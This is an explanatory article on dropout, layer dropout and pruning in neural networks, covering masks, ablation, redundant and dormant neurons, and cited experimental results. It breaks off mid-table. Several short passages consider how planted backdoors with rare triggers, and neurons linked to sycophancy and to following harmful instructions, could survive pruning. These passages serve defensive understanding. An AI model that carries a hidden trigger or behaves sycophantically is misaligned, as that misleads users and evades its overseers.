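# Dropout, layer dropout and pruning: what they remove from neural networks and what they leave

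## What dropout and pruning act on, and four kinds of component

Dropout and pruning are techniques for switching off parts of an artificial neural network. Dropout switches off random parts for a moment at a time during training, usually to improve performance on examples outside the training data. Pruning permanently deletes parts, usually after training, so that the network is smaller and takes less computation to run. Pruning dates from the late 1980s. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout under its present name.

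Some people also hope that dropout or pruning will remove parts of a network that do no good, including parts responsible for behaviour its makers do not want. A part can do no good in at least four different ways, and a method that finds one kind can easily miss another.

### Layers, loss and training

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a whole layer $l$ at once:

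$$h^{(l)} = \phi\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds the constants, and $\phi$ is often the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which turns every negative sum into zero. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley, 2026) uses this form to recognise handwritten digits. The network takes in 784 pixel values and outputs ten numbers, one per digit. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers.

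Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, averaged over examples. For a single example, the loss is about 0.1 if the right answer had probability 0.9 and about 2.3 if it had probability 0.1. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which pulls them all towards zero without deleting any.

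### Transformers as a running sum

Current language models are mostly transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) a transformer carries a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list instead of replacing it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) sets this out as a sum. For a single token, with $r_{\ell}$ standing for the stream after layer $\ell$, it comes to

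$$r_{\ell} = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell} + \sum_j \mathrm{head}_{\ell,j}$$

Each attention head in the layer adds one term, and so does the layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network of the kind described above. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that heads carry information from one token to another, and MLPs process the information that has arrived at each token. For instance, a head might bring "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP would then combine the two into a representation of the bridge in San Francisco.

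The MLP's contribution is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron multiplies its own row of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats both heads and MLP neurons as separate additive updates. Some models replace the single MLP with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

A component here is any part of a network that can be switched off, whether a weight, a unit, a head, an expert or a whole layer. This is easy in a transformer because heads and layers add their outputs to a running sum. Removing a head takes one term out of the sum, and the rest of the network still runs, although every later layer receives a changed sum.

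### Removal as a mask

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that says which components are off and which are on. For weights, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write the pruned network as $f(x;\, M \odot W')$, where $x$ is the input, $M$ the mask, $W'$ the weights, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. For units, *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) applies the mask to the activations:

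$$\tilde{h}_l(x; m) = m \odot h_l(x)$$

A mask of all ones gives back the original network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example of a layer with five hidden units in which the second and fifth are off, so $m = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0)$. The output no longer depends on those two units and their gradients are zero, so that training step does not change the weights into or out of them. Zeroing a unit's activation has the same effect as zeroing every weight that leads out of it, so masks on units and masks on weights are closely related.

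Dropout and pruning can use the same mask, but they differ in how long it lasts. In the original dropout procedure, Hinton and colleagues drew a new mask each time a training example was presented, leaving out each hidden unit with probability 0.5. This kept units from depending on particular other units being present, a problem they called co-adaptation. At test time they used the "mean network", which contains all the hidden units, with their outgoing weights halved because twice as many units are active. A network trained with dropout therefore keeps all its components, including any that someone would want to remove.

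Dropout during training changes how well a network performs when parts of it are later removed. Pan and colleagues showed this by also applying dropout at evaluation, at a rate set separately from the training rate. With a training rate of 0.1, more training data lowered the test loss when the evaluation rate was below about 0.6, but raised it at higher rates. With 70% of hidden units off at evaluation, networks trained at rates between roughly 0.25 and 0.7 still improved with more data. These were small digit classifiers, with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units, and the numbers may not carry over to language models.

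Pruning chooses one mask and keeps it. Most methods in Blalock and colleagues' survey of 81 papers follow the same steps: train the network to convergence, score each weight or larger structure, delete according to the scores, then train the remainder further to recover lost accuracy (fine-tuning). They often repeat the pruning and fine-tuning several times. The formula uses $W'$ instead of the original $W$ because the surviving weights may change too. A change in a pruned network's behaviour could therefore come from the deletions or from the further training.

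### Ablation, and neurons with several jobs

Researchers use masks for measurement as well. Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. If $L_D$ is the loss on a set of data $D$, and $m^{-i}$ is the mask with a zero for component $i$ and ones everywhere else, the effect of removing that component is

$$\Delta_i(D) = L_D\left(m^{-i}\right) - L_D\left(\mathbf{1}\right)$$

A large positive value means the network does worse without the component, and a negative value means it does better. Many importance scores used in pruning estimate this quantity, or a similar one, with little compute.

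The $D$ in the formula matters a good deal. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that removing the neurons that respond to the financial sense of "bank" made a model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions but did not change its predictions of sentences about river banks. Someone who scored those neurons only on sentences about river banks would conclude that they did nothing.

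Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this overlap and adds that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it, when feature directions do not line up with individual neurons. In either case, deleting a polysemantic neuron disturbs several functions, both wanted and unwanted.

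It is still unclear how common this is. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 proposal by Nick Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across related patterns. The paper also reports finding thousands of small neuron groups with recognisable functions in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of fresh prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, but most prompts remain unexplained.

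### Four kinds of unhelpful component

A redundant component does work that other components also do. In one of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found, six neurons spread over six layers raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then removed every possible combination of the six. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more from the original. With all six neurons present, it was 0.06. Removing any one of them, including the one that could produce most of the effect alone, left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

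If the neurons were ablated one at a time, each of the six would therefore score as nearly worthless, and a rule that deleted all six because of their scores would destroy the ability. Whether a component is redundant depends on which others are still in place. Redundancy also varies between groups. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

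A dormant component is hardly active on the data at hand. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, mathematics, code, legal documents and other material through the OPT family of models. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the MLP neurons never activated. The layers with many such neurons were all in the first half of the network. Because OPT uses ReLU, a neuron that never activates adds nothing to the output, so $\Delta_i(D)$ is exactly zero. Voita and colleagues leave open whether these neurons are incapable of activating or correspond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the data.

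Later evidence is mixed. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, examined the open-weight model Rnj-1 and found that 99.7% of the neurons it classed as dead were dead on every dataset tested, across mathematics, code and ordinary prose, which suggests that they contribute little anywhere. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the neurons inactive on a given example stayed inactive across a whole test set, and advises pruning with caution. The two results are compatible because being inactive on one example is a far weaker condition than being inactive on several large datasets. But neither could rule out a neuron that responds only to a string absent from the test data, as a planted backdoor might.

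A component is harmful to accuracy when the network makes fewer mistakes without it. The textbook case is fitted noise, where training tunes some units to accidents of the training set and they cause errors on new examples. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar kind of component, neurons behind shortcuts that work on one dataset and fail on another, such as linking a keyword to a particular answer choice. Using about ten examples per task, they scored MLP neurons by their influence on the model's most confident answer. They then tried deleting the top-scoring neurons in one layer at a time and chose the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy rose from 44.90% to 49.68%. Gains on other tests ranged from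 0.67 to 7.60 points, and deleting neurons at random generally did not help.

Ali and colleagues deleted neurons that were among the most influential in their layer. An ordinary pruning rule deletes whatever has the least influence, so it would have kept them. Finding that their influence was harmful required checking answers on the target task. Blalock and colleagues note that light pruning sometimes raises accuracy, which fits the idea that networks contain some harmful parts, but when fine-tuning follows the deletion, the extra training may account for some of the gain.

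An undesirable component supports behaviour that people do not want, whether or not it lowers the loss. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes neurons associated with hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. Amplifying these neurons' activations made models more likely to go along with false premises, misleading context and harmful instructions. It also made them more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The neurons date from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to pre-training and to supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The ordinary loss produced these tendencies, so there is no reason to expect a score built from the same loss to single them out for removal. $\Delta_i(D)$ could even be positive for such neurons if they also help a model follow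 reasonable requests. The amplification results show that the neurons can drive the behaviour, but not that the behaviour would disappear without them.

The four kinds of component (redundant, dormant, harmful to accuracy and undesirable) overlap. A planted backdoor can be both dormant and undesirable, and several redundant neurons can support an unwanted habit, so that deleting any one of them changes nothing. A component may also change category when the data change, as the "bank" neurons would. Dropout selects components at random, without scoring them. A pruning rule ranks and deletes components using only a score computed from the weights or from particular data, so it can target only the kinds that its score can pick out on the data it uses.

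## Unit dropout: random omission during training

Although dropout selects units at random, it can affect which functions a network learns and how many units share each of them.

### One training step

Take a layer whose units have activations $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and let $p$ be the probability of dropping a unit. For each training example, the procedure draws a number $m_j$ for every unit, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. It then replaces each activation with

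$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{m_j\, h_j}{1-p}$$

The next layer receives these masked values, and the network computes its output and loss as usual. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients layer by layer starting from the loss, runs only through the surviving units. The next example gets a new mask. After training, the network uses neither the masks nor the division.

The division by $1-p$ keeps the average right. A unit is on with probability $1-p$ and then counts $1/(1-p)$ times as much, so the average of $\tilde{h}_j$ over many masks is $h_j$. The 2012 version left the activations alone during training and shrank the weights afterwards. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, note that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match. (Their $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, the reverse of the usage here.)

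Suppose four units have activations 2, 1, 4 and 3, and their weights to a single output are 1, 2, −0.5 and 1. Their contributions are 2, 2, −2 and 3, so the output is 5. At $p = 0.5$, dropout with the mask $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ turns off the second and fourth units and doubles the other two activations to 4 and 8. The output becomes $4 \times 1 + 8 \times (-0.5) = 0$. The opposite mask gives 10, and the average over all 16 possible masks is 5.

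Suppose the target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error. With the first mask the output is 4 too low, so the gradients for the four weights are −16, 0, −32 and 0. A step of size 0.01 moves the first weight to 1.16 and the third to −0.18. The thinned network's output rises from 0 to 3.2, much closer to the target, but the full network's output rises from 5 to 6.6, further from it. Only the average update over many masks moves the full network in a useful direction. Srivastava and colleagues give this noise in the updates as a major reason why dropout networks typically take two to three times as long to train, because each example in effect trains a different random architecture.

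### Co-adaptation and averaging

Hinton and colleagues gave two reasons why dropout should help. One is that it reduces co-adaptation. Ordinary training computes each weight's gradient given the current behaviour of all the other units, so one unit can end up correcting another's mistakes. These co-adapted units can fit the training set very well but fail on new examples. Dropout may remove any of the other units, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to all play their parts.

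Their most direct evidence comes from two autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their own input), each with 256 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. Both networks reconstructed test images about equally well. Many units in the dropout network appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots, while single units in the other did not seem to detect anything recognisable. This is a judgement by eye on one small network, but it fits the theory. The average activation was also lower with dropout, at about 0.7 compared with about 2.0, and most activations were close to zero. Dropout made the activations sparse but left all 256 units in place.

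The other reason dropout helps is that it approximates averaging many different networks, which usually lowers error. A network with $n$ units that dropout can turn off has $2^n$ possible masks. Each mask defines a thinned network, and all the thinned networks share one set of weights. The full network approximates their average prediction in a single pass. For one hidden layer followed by a softmax (the function that turns outputs into probabilities), Hinton and colleagues state that the full network's prediction exactly matches the geometric mean of the thinned networks' predictions. In deeper networks, the match is only approximate. Srivastava and colleagues tested the approximation by sampling thinned networks and averaging their predictions. They needed about 50 samples per test image to match the full network's performance, and more samples made little difference.

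Averaging the thinned networks cancels errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. Since they all learn from the same data, an undesirable behavior that lowers the training loss would probably appear in most of them.

On the MNIST test set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard feedforward network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping 20% of the pixels. Their networks also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement. In a later comparison on one architecture, Srivastava and colleagues found that adding dropout lowered the error rate from 1.35% to 1.05% when the network used the cap, and from 1.62% to 1.25% when it used weight decay instead.

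### Dropout as a penalty on weights

In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, we can calculate dropout's average effect exactly. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of input $j$ on example $i$, $w_j$ its weight and $y_i$ the target. Dropout replaces $x_{ij}$ with $m_{ij} x_{ij}/(1-p)$, which makes the prediction random.

The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. The mean here is the ordinary prediction without dropout. For the variance, each $m_{ij}$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $1-p$ turns this into $p(1-p)/(1-p)^2 = p/(1-p)$. The masks are independent, so the variances of the separate terms simply add up. Summing over all the examples gives

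$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j \tilde{x}_{ij}\Big)^2\right] = \sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\, \lVert x_j \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert x_j \rVert^2 = \sum_i x_{ij}^2$ is the squared norm of input $j$ over the training set. The last term is the penalty. In the four-unit example it is $4 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 21$, on top of a squared error of only 1. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive the same penalty with an extra factor of one half, because their loss is half the squared error.

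The penalty has a consequence for redundancy. Set $p = 0.5$, so that $p/(1-p) = 1$, and suppose several units carry exactly the same signal, each with a norm of 1. The network needs a total weight of 1 on that signal and can divide it up however it likes:

| Identical units | Weight on each | Penalty | Chance that all are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/16 |

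Without dropout, all three arrangements make the same predictions. During training, the one with four units has the lowest expected loss because its output varies least from mask to mask.

Dropout also shrinks a function less when the function is spread over several units. If the target equals the signal, the best weight for a single unit under dropout is 0.5, half of what accurate prediction would need. The best total weight is about 0.67 for two identical units and 0.8 for four.

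This calculation is the same whether or not people want the function. If a keyword shortcut lowers the training loss, it too incurs a smaller dropout penalty when four units share it, and deleting one of the four then leaves three quarters of the effect in place. Wager and colleagues prove that in generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the penalty does not depend on the labels, so it contains no information about which answers are right or acceptable.

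Ordinary weight decay would also favour spreading in this example, since it penalises $\sum_j w_j^2$. The dropout penalty, however, multiplies each squared weight by the square of its input. Doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weight therefore reduces the weight-decay penalty on that weight but leaves the dropout penalty unchanged.

This matters most for inputs that are usually zero. Weight decay charges for a large weight even if the input is active on only a few examples, whereas dropout charges only for the examples on which it is active. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability $q_i$ of a yes-or-no outcome, Wager and colleagues find that the penalty is approximately

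$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\sum_j q_i(1-q_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

The factor $q_i(1-q_i)$ is 0.25 when the model assigns both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it assigns one class a probability of 99%. A rare feature can therefore have a large weight with little penalty if the model makes a confident prediction whenever the feature is active.

They tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where some of the useful features were active, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for weight decay. Over the whole test set, the figures were 55% and 53%. Dropout's advantage with rare, useful features helps in document classification, where a rare word may determine the topic. A rare trigger phrase that determines the answer would be similarly rare and predictive,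 although the experiment did not involve planted behaviour.

### How far this carries to deep networks

The formula is exact for a linear output layer with squared error if its input activations stay fixed. In a real network, these activations change during training, and noise from earlier layers passes through nonlinear functions before reaching the output. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the approximations available for logistic regression become weaker with each added layer and do not apply directly to deep networks.

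Theorists have partly extended the result. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) lists work on single-hidden-layer networks, deep linear networks and shallow ReLU networks in which averaging out the dropout noise leads to a nuclear-norm penalty. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it favours matrices with few independent directions. In *Information Geometry of Dropout Training*, Kimura and Hino (2022) argue that dropout in neural networks corresponds to a penalty based on Fisher information, and support this with numerical experiments. Fisher information measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the parameters. None of these results shows that a transformer trained with dropout will store each function in several places.

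Exact copies of units also seem less likely than partial overlap between them, which would still reduce the effect of deleting a single unit. Srivastava and colleagues call duplicating every unit "a poor solution" for protecting a network from dropout, for the same reason that repeating each message is a poor way to deal with a noisy line. Better codes use the same number of signals to protect many messages jointly. The spare units in the table above had no other use, but in a trained network every duplicate takes up a unit that could have done other work.

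Training with dropout does not always prepare a network for the permanent deletion of units. In *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier, ResNet-32, on the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset and then deleted the units with the smallest weights in each layer. With 20% of the units deleted, accuracy was 80.34% for the network trained without dropout and 25.05% for the one trained with ordinary unit dropout at a rate of 0.25. This may be because dropout moved more of the useful computation into units with small weights, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

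### Variants that lead to deletion

Some variants of dropout use random omission to decide what to delete. Ordinary dropout applies one fixed rate to a whole layer. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) showed how to make the rate adapt to the data. In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) gave each weight its own rate, with no upper limit.

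Their method multiplies each weight by random noise with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. This $\alpha$ corresponds to $p/(1-p)$, the same factor as in the penalty above, so a large $\alpha$ means a drop rate close to 1. The training objective combines the fit to the data with a term that favours large values of $\alpha$. If the predictions depend on a weight's exact value, noise makes the fit much worse, so $\alpha$ stays small. For other weights, $\alpha$ grows and the weight shrinks towards zero, since a large noisy weight would corrupt the output. After training, the researchers deleted every weight with $\log \alpha$ above 3, equivalent to a drop rate of more than 95%.

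On LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, this left one weight in 280, and the error was 0.75%, compared with 0.80% for the original. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 was left with one weight in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%. It had to start from trained weights, because when it started from random ones, too many disappeared before they could become useful.

In another experiment, more relevant to unwanted behaviour, Molchanov and colleagues gave the training images random labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. Networks trained with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5 still memorised the labels. Training with variational dropout from scratch removed every weight, leaving a network that made the same prediction for every image. But when a network had already memorised the labels, further training with variational dropout could preserve the memorisation,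 even though the empty network scored better on the training objective. The researchers say the effect needs more thorough study.

Targeted dropout chooses what to drop using the pruning rule that will be applied later. At each training step, it ranks the weights or units by magnitude, takes the lowest fraction $\gamma$ as candidates, and drops each candidate with probability $\alpha$ (not the variance $\alpha$ above). With $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the top quarter always stays on, and an average of 62.5% of all weights or units are on at each step. A candidate that becomes important can grow in magnitude and leave the lowest fraction, after which it is no longer dropped.

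Gomez and colleagues explain the effect using a network that averages the outputs of two separate subnetworks, each able to produce the right answer. Applying dropout only to the subnetwork with smaller weights disturbs an output that the other could have got right alone. Training can remove the disturbance by pushing the weaker subnetwork's output weights towards zero, which they call "killing" it. Targeted dropout therefore encourages the network to concentrate computation in the part that will survive pruning, whereas uniform dropout encourages it to keep several copies, as in the duplicate-unit example.

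In the ResNet-32 test, a network trained with ordinary dropout fell to 25.05% accuracy after losing 20% of its units, while one trained with targeted dropout at $\gamma = \alpha = 0.5$ kept 91.63%. After losing 90% of its individual weights, a network trained with a more aggressive setting of targeted dropout kept 92.48% accuracy, compared with 14.63% for one trained without dropout. On English-German translation, a transformer trained with targeted dropout scored 24.07 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, after losing 70% of its weights, compared with 8.89 without targeted dropout. But with $\gamma = \alpha = 0.5$, accuracy after unit pruning fell from 88.41% with 50% of units deleted to 26.55% with 60% deleted, just past the fraction that training had targeted.

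In all these cases the aim was to remove parts of the network while keeping its abilities. The parts to delete are those with small weights. The training loss determines which abilities move into the large weights, so an unwanted ability that helps with the training data would move there too.

DropConnect, another variant, applies the random mask to individual weights, so a unit can lose some of its connections and keep others. LayerDrop skips whole layers at random.

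### Dropout in language models

Dropout reduces overfitting, so its benefit depends on how much a network overfits. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on sets of 100 to 50,000 digit images. With 100 or 500 images, dropout did not help, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise dropout added. With more data, the benefit grew, peaked and then declined. On a set of more than 200,000 news articles, dropout cut the error only from 31.05% to 29.62%, and they suggested that overfitting was not a serious problem with that much data.

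Large language models often go through their pre-training text only once (a single epoch), which gives them little chance to overfit. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps in this setting. They trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained Pythia, a model that predicts the next token, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, mainly comparing dropout rates of 0 and 0.3.

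The models without dropout came out ahead on every measure of capability:

- Both kinds of model had lower loss on text held back from training.
- The Pythia models did better on BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.
- BERT did better at answering questions about passages (SQuAD), and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

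In a further run, the larger Pythia model did better with a dropout rate of 0.15 than with 0.3, but still worse than with no dropout. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training, which earlier work had proposed as a way to reduce underfitting, also gave worse results than no dropout.

They also tried to edit facts in the BERT models, which gives some indication of how training had stored those facts. They shuffled the answers to a set of factual statements, trained an edit to make the model produce the new answers, and tested it on phrasings the edit had not seen. Edits made with MEND, which converts gradients into weight changes, succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout. The difference was statistically significant but very small, since all the success rates they plotted lay between about 99.2% and 99.7%. Edits made with ReFT, which changes the model's internal representations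 but not its weights, showed no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. This agrees with the penalty calculation. However, they did not look for the copies, and a gap of less than half a percentage point is weak evidence that the copies exist.

Liu and colleagues write that developers no longer use dropout for large language models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all from 2018 to 2020, used a rate of 0.1, and the report on LLaMA, an open model from 2023, does not mention dropout. LLaMA's developers may have used dropout without reporting it, and Liu and colleagues only tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so it is likely but not established that the largest models of 2026 are pre-trained without dropout. Fine-tuning differs because it often repeats a small dataset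 several times. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT, at 0.1 for SQuAD and 0.15 for MNLI, even for the models they had pre-trained without it.

If a large model was trained without dropout, dropout cannot be the cause of any redundancy or self-repair in it. Self-repair is when the remaining parts of a network make up for a removed part.

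## Layer dropout and the removal of whole layers

Layer dropout switches off whole layers at random during training, where unit dropout switches off single units. It relies on residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output. Wang, Xiao and Zhu (2020), in *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, write this as

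$$x_{i+1} = x_i + Q_i\,\mathrm{Layer}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input to layer $i$, and $Q_i$ is randomly set to 0 or 1. The layer works as usual when $Q_i$ is 1, but when $Q_i$ is 0, $x_{i+1}$ equals $x_i$, so the next layer receives the skipped layer's input. Without the residual connection, $x_{i+1}$ would be just $Q_i\,\mathrm{Layer}(x_i)$, and a single zero would erase everything the earlier layers had computed.

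Skipping a layer can still do damage. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) expect more damage from skipping early layers, which have more layers after them, and little damage from skipping any layer whose output is close to its input.

### Stochastic depth

In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016), Huang, Sun and colleagues trained very deep image classifiers by randomly skipping layers. In a network with hundreds of layers, gradients can shrink almost to nothing on their way back to the early layers, and training can take weeks. The classifiers were residual networks (ResNets), which consist of blocks of a few layers each, with a residual connection around every block. For each small batch of training images, the procedure randomly switches each block on or off and does no computation for the blocks that are off.

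Early blocks extract simple features that later blocks need, so Huang and colleagues skipped them less often. With $L$ blocks, the probability $s_\ell$ that block $\ell$ stays on falls in a straight line:

$$s_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\,(1 - s_L)$$

In a network of 54 blocks with a final survival rate of 0.5, the first block is active in 99% of training steps, the 27th in 75% and the last in 50%. The survival rates add up to $(3 \times 54 - 1)/4 = 40.25$, so about 40 blocks are active on average, and training takes about a quarter less time. At test time the network uses all 54 blocks and multiplies each block's contribution by its survival rate, much as the 2012 version of dropout halved the outgoing weights.

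On CIFAR-10, stochastic depth lowered the test error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25%, whereas ordinary unit dropout gave almost no improvement on the same kind of network. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the error was slightly higher with stochastic depth (21.98%) than without it (21.78%). The finished network still contains every block, just as a network trained with unit dropout still contains every unit.

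### LayerDrop

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, wanted to train one transformer and cut it to different depths later. Their method, LayerDrop, skips each layer independently during training with the same probability at every depth, usually 0.2. After training, the user chooses a fraction $p$ of the layers to remove, and the "every other" rule removes each layer whose number is a multiple of $\lfloor 1/p \rfloor$, the whole-number part of $1/p$. In a 12-layer model, the rule removes layers 4, 8 and 12 when $p = 1/4$, and all the even-numbered layers when $p = 1/2$.

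The rule does not depend on what any layer does. Fan and colleagues also tried searching for the best combination of layers on held-out data and learning a separate drop rate for each layer, but neither worked much better. But removing the first or last half of a network was particularly harmful, and when they cut a language model to eight layers in many random ways, removing a layer at either end hurt performance the most.

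To keep $r$ of a network's $N$ layers after pruning, a layer dropout rate of $1 - r/N$ makes the average depth in training equal to the target depth. For cutting 12 layers to six, this gives a rate of 0.5. In practice the networks could be pruned more than this formula suggests, and Fan and colleagues recommend 0.5 only for very small final models.

They compared a 12-layer RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) cut to six layers with models that had six layers from the start, including DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT. Besides MNLI, they tested the models on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

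| Six-layer model | MNLI | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained with six layers | 82.3 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| DistilBERT | 81.6 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 92.7 |
| RoBERTa with LayerDrop, cut from 12 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |

The cut model did about as well as the model trained with fewer layers, and better on MRPC. With three layers, the cut model did worse on MRPC, scoring 75.1 against the other model's 79.4. The main practical gain is that one training run produces models of many depths.

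Networks trained without LayerDrop perform badly when cut this way. Wang, Xiao and Zhu took an ordinary translation model with 12 encoder layers, which process the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which produce the translation. When they cut it to one layer of each, it scored 0.14 BLEU, compared with 30.36 for a model trained at that size. In their main comparison, a LayerDrop model cut to the same size scored 28.50, about three points below a separately trained model.

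They attribute the remaining gap to a mismatch between training and use. A six-layer network has 20 three-layer subnetworks. LayerDrop spreads its training over all of these and over subnetworks of all other depths, but the rule of keeping every other layer uses only one of the 20. A model they trained instead on a short list of fixed subnetworks beat both LayerDrop and separate training at 20 of 24 combinations of depths.

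Fan and colleagues say that they drop groups of weights together to induce redundancy between groups, much as the dropout penalty favours spreading a function over several units. At a drop rate of 0.2, a function that only one layer can perform is missing from 20% of training passes, but a function that either of two layers can perform is missing from only 4%. Fan and colleagues did not trace which layers performed particular functions, so their LayerDrop experiments do not show whether layers came to duplicate each other's work.

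### Stopping early with LayerSkip

Layer dropout can also prepare a model for early exit, in which it predicts the next token from an intermediate layer's output and skips the remaining layers. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) first checked how much computation early exit could save in an ordinary model. They gave Llama 1 7B a coding prompt and found the layer at which the prediction for each generated token stopped changing. On average, this was layer 23.45 of 32, so even exiting at exactly the right layer for every token would save only about a quarter of the computation.

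LayerSkip trains the model to depend less on its later layers. The probability of skipping a layer during training rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last. With a maximum of 0.1, a layer halfway through a 32-layer model has a probability of about 0.04. The loss also includes the error of predictions made from intermediate layers. These predictions all use the model's single output head, the component that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

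The table gives results for Llama 2 7B after further training with LayerSkip, both at full depth and when stopped after 16 of its 32 layers. TriviaQA is a set of open-ended factual questions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 8.

| | Full depth, original | Full depth, LayerSkip | 16 layers, original | 16 layers, LayerSkip |
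|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 58.5 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |

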